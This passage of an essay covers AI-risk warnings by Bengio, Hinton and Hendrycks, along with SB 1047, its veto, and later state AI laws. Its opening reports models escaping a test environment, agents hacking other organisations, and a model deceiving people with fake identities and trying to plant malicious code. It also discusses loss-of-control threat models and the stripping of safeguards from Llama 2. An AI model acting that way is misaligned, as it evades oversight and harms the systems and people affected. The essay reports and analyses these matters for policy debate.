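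The July attack was one of several. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into other systems, and Meta disclosed in August that one of its agents had hacked into another organisation. Egan also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. In September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards in response to the July attack.

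These incidents are harder to dismiss as marketing than the Claude Code campaign was, because the companies were reporting failures of their own security. The incidents also fit Bengio's point that a model's competence can serve any goal. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist, told CNN that the models were amoral rather than evil and were "just trying to complete their goals".

### How Bengio and Hinton changed their emphasis

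In 2023, Bengio listed deliberate misuse first and loss of control third among the scenarios that worried him. After the attack on Hugging Face, he talked mainly about loss of control. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI.

A week later Bengio told the news agency AFP that the central threat was agents acting autonomously. He warned of agents that could "get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company", according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He said the extreme case was the destruction of humanity, but that shutting down a banking system would still be very serious. He also said people like him had long expected this. He had indeed described an AI breaking into other computers in his testimony three years earlier.

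Hinton shifted his emphasis in the same direction, but less far. At Ai4 he said he expected smarter systems to have "more and more ability to escape control". In late September he explained how an AI system might adopt sub-goals that lead it to push people aside. He still mentioned bad actors, with Vladimir Putin as his example, as in 2023. But he added that an AI might come to want to get rid of people "even if it's not a bad actor" who gives it its goal.

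The two men shifted to talking about agents that acted without permission because the new evidence was about such agents. This doesn't mean that either had come to think misuse less likely. But anyone quoting their statements from autumn 2026 as warnings about criminals would need to check which danger they meant.

### Hinton's "Chernobyl"

In November 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he was imagining an AI-powered attack on energy generation, not necessarily a nuclear accident. The attack would cause "a massive brownout" and take down power grids or the world's financial system for an extended period. Hinton thought that the world could recover, and that the shock might make world leaders "other than Trump" pay attention.

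Landymore writes that the attack could come from AI systems acting on their own or from people directing them. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* emphasizes people more, describing a risk that AI "could be used" to shut down financial systems or cause brownouts. Later that month, Kennedy's (2026) *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* reported an interview in which Hinton talked about superintelligent AI getting rid of humanity, a different and much larger danger than a blackout from which the world recovers.

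The comparison with Chernobyl blurs the distinction further. Hendrycks and colleagues use the 1986 disaster as an example of an organisational accident, meaning one caused by an institution handling a dangerous technology badly. By that definition, a criminal who used AI to black out a city would be committing sabotage, not causing an accident, and the closest thing so far to a small AI Chernobyl is the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own tests.

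Hinton's forecast is still easier to check than most of the three's warnings, because it describes a kind of event and has a deadline, the end of 2027. A blackout alone would not confirm it, since Russian hackers caused one in Ukraine in 2015, long before ChatGPT. Investigators would have to show that AI did a large part of the work and that the damage was far greater than a few hours without power.

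## What did they want done, and what became of SB 1047?

In 2023 Bengio and Hendrycks asked for much tougher rules than any American state has adopted since. The California bill they backed a year later, SB 1047, was a compromise, but the governor still vetoed it. California's next law kept most of the bill's publishing and reporting requirements but dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models.

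### What they asked for in 2023

Bengio told the Senate that an AI system can cause major harm only under certain conditions. He grouped these into four factors that governments can influence:

- Access: who can use powerful systems, and under what rules. His comparison was with passenger jets, which very few people may fly.
- Misalignment: how far a system's behaviour departs from its operators' intentions and society's values.
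- Raw intellectual power: how well a system understands the world and makes plans, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and data.
- Scope of actions: how much harm a system can do, directly or through people, and how well society can limit it.

The risk of misuse depends mostly on who has access to a model. A model that did whatever its operator wanted would be less likely to escape control, but it would be just as useful to a terrorist.

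Bengio based his proposals on these factors. He wanted licences for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, independent audits, and automatic screening of requests for signs of terrorism. He also wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that developers offer their most dangerous systems only through cloud services, after checking who the customer is. They also proposed that developers of general-purpose models try to remove biological knowledge from them, and be required to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before releasing it openly. The *Overview* also recommends defences that work whether or not an attacker used AI, such as monitoring wastewater for pathogens and making better protective equipment.

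Their other main remedy was legal liability, such as strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. They argued that this would push companies to reduce risks and buy insurance. They also warned against going too far and keeping AI in a few trusted hands, because governments or companies could then use it to entrench their own power.

### What SB 1047 would have required

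State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and both houses passed the final version in late August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model, if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

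The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

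The bill covered both misuse and loss of control. The 2025 Chinese espionage campaign would probably not have counted as a critical harm, because nobody reported damage close to the scale the bill required.

The bill also contained something close to a legal test of uplift, because it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But the test depended only on whether the information was available, not on how well a model explained it. A developer could have argued that harm from coaching a novice through published methods didn't count, although coaching is one of the main ways a model might help with laboratory work.

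Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

The bill also required yearly independent audits from 2026, protected whistleblowers, and gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under this rule. The bill also required companies that rented out large clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

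The attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

### Hendrycks's role and the Gray Swan dispute

Hendrycks says in *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People* that Wiener asked the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, to make technical suggestions and co-sponsor the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists two other co-sponsors, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice.

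Accounts differ on how much of the bill the Action Fund wrote. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credits Hendrycks with "a big role in drafting" it. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication hostile to the bill, alleged that the Action Fund had effectively written it. Hendrycks also lobbied for the bill. He explained it to Elon Musk, whose company xAI he advised for $1 a year, and Musk endorsed it within days.

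On 19 July 2024, Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company that had launched publicly that week. Its tools seemed well placed to supply the data the bill's audits would need, so Hendrycks could have profited from a law he had helped write.

Gray Swan (2024) replied six days later that it took no position on the bill and would not become an auditing company. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million.

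Pirate Wires' criticism was reasonable at the time. A co-sponsor of a bill that requires audits shouldn't own part of a company that might sell services for them, whatever the company's plans. But Hendrycks removed his financial interest by giving up the stake two months before the governor's decision, and the dispute has no bearing on whether the bill was any good.

### Bengio and Hinton call it the bare minimum

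On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

They defended the bill largely by listing what it left out. Companies would need no licence or permission, would assess their own risks, and would not face strict liability even after a catastrophe. Bengio had asked for licences a year earlier, and Hendrycks's paper had suggested strict liability, so both were supporting a much weaker law than they had proposed.

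The letter argues that if the risks are science fiction, as critics charged, companies should have no problem with being accountable for them. Hendrycks used the same argument, but it is weak because a company has to pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if the danger is imaginary.

### The case against the bill

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the most prominent case against SB 1047 in *'The Godmother of AI'* (Li, 2024). She objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse, which no developer can fully predict. She was especially worried about "budding coders and entrepreneurs", and she also wrote that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

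Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied to Li that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, far more than a budding coder could spend. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care, not to foresee everything. But Li was right that it didn't address bias or deepfakes, which it was never meant to do.

Neither Li nor Bengio was a neutral commentator. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Li was reportedly building an AI start-up. Wiener's office facilitated Bengio's article, according to a note beneath it.

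The AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng argued in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) that legislators should regulate applications, not a general-purpose technology. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that its maker can't guarantee nobody will use it in a bomb. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, replied on his blog thezvi that nobody can enforce limits on use once a dangerous system exists.

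Ng's argument works well for products such as medical devices, whose makers want to obey the law, but less well for weapons. Using AI to build a bioweapon is already a crime, and someone planning mass murder won't be deterred by another rule about applications. Unlike a motor, an AI model can also explain to its user how to build a bomb.

OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks, because they are a matter of national security and it has the relevant experts. It warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California also opposed the bill.

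Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was exaggerating slightly, because OpenAI did object to having the attorney general and a new state board enforce it. Bengio said that he too would prefer a federal law, but that Congress was gridlocked. He and Hinton also pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office.

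Hendrycks answered the worry about innovation with the example of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. Regulators responded with costly new rules, and the industry stopped expanding for 30 years. He argued that sensible rules for AI now could prevent a similar disaster. But he admitted that stricter rules might not have prevented the accident, and his example also shows how much heavy regulation can damage an industry.

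### Open-weight models

The hardest dispute was over open-weight models. Fortune (2024) lists Li, Ng and Yann LeCun among the bill's opponents. Meta, where LeCun then worked, had released the weights of its Llama models.

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told senators that people had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A developer can close a misused account, as Anthropic did with the Chinese hackers, but it can't recall weights that strangers have copied onto their own computers. Bengio concluded that a regulator, not a company's chief executive, should decide whether to release a powerful model openly.

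Li and Ng replied that openness has large benefits. Students and academics who can't afford to train a large model can study an open one, and Ng wrote that such research finds flaws and ways to fix them. Open models also give the big AI companies competition. They can also help with defence, since a hospital or bank can run one on its own machines to look for security flaws without sending its code to anyone.

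Bengio accepted part of this. He warned in the same statement that a single closed system far ahead of the others would concentrate power dangerously. He proposed a group of publicly funded non-profit laboratories in several democracies, which would share their work with each other but not with everyone.

Li's main complaint about SB 1047 was its "kill switch". She feared that programmers would not build on a model that its developer could turn off. But under the final bill, a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, not those that other people had downloaded.

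The bill would have restricted open release in a different way. A developer would have had to assess what others could do by modifying its model, including by removing its safeguards, and its duty of care would have covered modified copies. If a model could seriously help with a weapon, its developer could not have relied much on safeguards that anyone can remove for a few hundred dollars. Bengio acknowledged that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for future open models.

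This seems a reasonable compromise, because the restriction depended on what a model could do. The studies published by 2024 had found no significant uplift in biology, so developers could probably have released that year's open models under the bill. The argument for restriction gets stronger as models improve, and a mistaken release can't be undone. But a state law has little power over a developer that publishes weights from abroad, and OpenAI had a fair point that the federal government is better placed to weigh the risks and benefits of openness.

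Ng also suggested that companies with closed models had lobbied for regulation to hold back open competitors. That doesn't fit SB 1047 very well, since OpenAI opposed it, though Anthropic said after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) argued that it could give people "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that it didn't take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting, and that it wasn't based on enough evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

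But he rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

Supporters of the bill were scornful of Newsom's point about small models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, called it "disingenuous" to veto a bill for not going far enough. Newsom's complaint doesn't justify a veto, because a bill that misses some dangerous models is still better than no bill if its other provisions are worthwhile.

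But the complaint was sound. Many of the biological design tools that worry experts are small. From 2027, state officials could have changed the bill's computing power threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so they could not have extended the bill to these tools.

Bengio's 2023 statement had already given the best defence of a size threshold. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a regulator that wants to act beforehand needs a rough proxy for capability. Computing power can serve as one because the most capable models take the most of it. This also partly answers Newsom's point about risky settings, because a developer can't know in advance where people will use a general-purpose model.

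Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

### What came after

Hendrycks turned his attention to national governments. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks had become an adviser to Scale in November 2024, for $12 a year.

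Much of their strategy concerns rivalry between states, but one part aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. They compare AI to the materials for nuclear weapons. They argue that governments should track advanced AI chips to keep them from smugglers, companies should protect model weights from theft, and developers should build in safeguards against misuse. This approach treats weapons risks as a matter of national security, as OpenAI had wanted. It does little about weights that a company chooses to publish, unless a government also restricts their release.

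Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill requires developers to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but sets no standards for how well they must do it. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law has been in force since January 2026.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
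|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Yearly independent audits | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Identity checks on customers of computing clusters | Yes | No |

The most important provision of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out was the ban on releasing a model that was too dangerous. The attorney general could have sued a company for breaking it. A company can meet most of SB 53's requirements by honestly describing a weak safety plan and then following it.

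Two other states restored some of what California had dropped. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as SB 1047. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, while SB 1047 would have allowed $10 million or more for a newly trained model that caused harm.

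Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 1047 would have required such audits from 2026.

### What Hinton and Bengio wanted in September 2026

By September 2026 the leading AI companies were themselves talking about slowing down. Ma reports that Hinton called this better than nothing but not enough, and said the government needs independent evaluators to test models. Hinton compares regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. He said senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe.

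An evaluator of this kind would do more than an auditor, who checks whether a company has followed the rules and its own safety plan. The evaluator would test the model and might find a danger that the plan doesn't cover.

Bengio went further on 23 September in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He listed "catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists" first among three global threats, before concentrated power and loss of control. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He also called for compulsory liability insurance and for frontier AI to be licensed, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy are.

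The two proposals differ on who has to check whether a model is safe. Hinton's evaluators would look for problems on the government's behalf. Bengio argued in 2023 that companies should instead have to prove the riskiest models safe before releasing them, because that gives them more reason to invest in safety. The Food and Drug Administration's process is closer to Bengio's proposal, since a drug company has to run the trials and submit the results.

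Insurance would put a price on the risk. If an insurer thought a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, it would have to charge at least $10 million a year, and a developer with better safeguards could pay less. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base such an estimate on, and none could pay for a pandemic that killed millions. Nuclear energy, one of Bengio's examples, has a similar problem. American law requires nuclear plants to carry insurance, but it also caps what operators owe after an accident.
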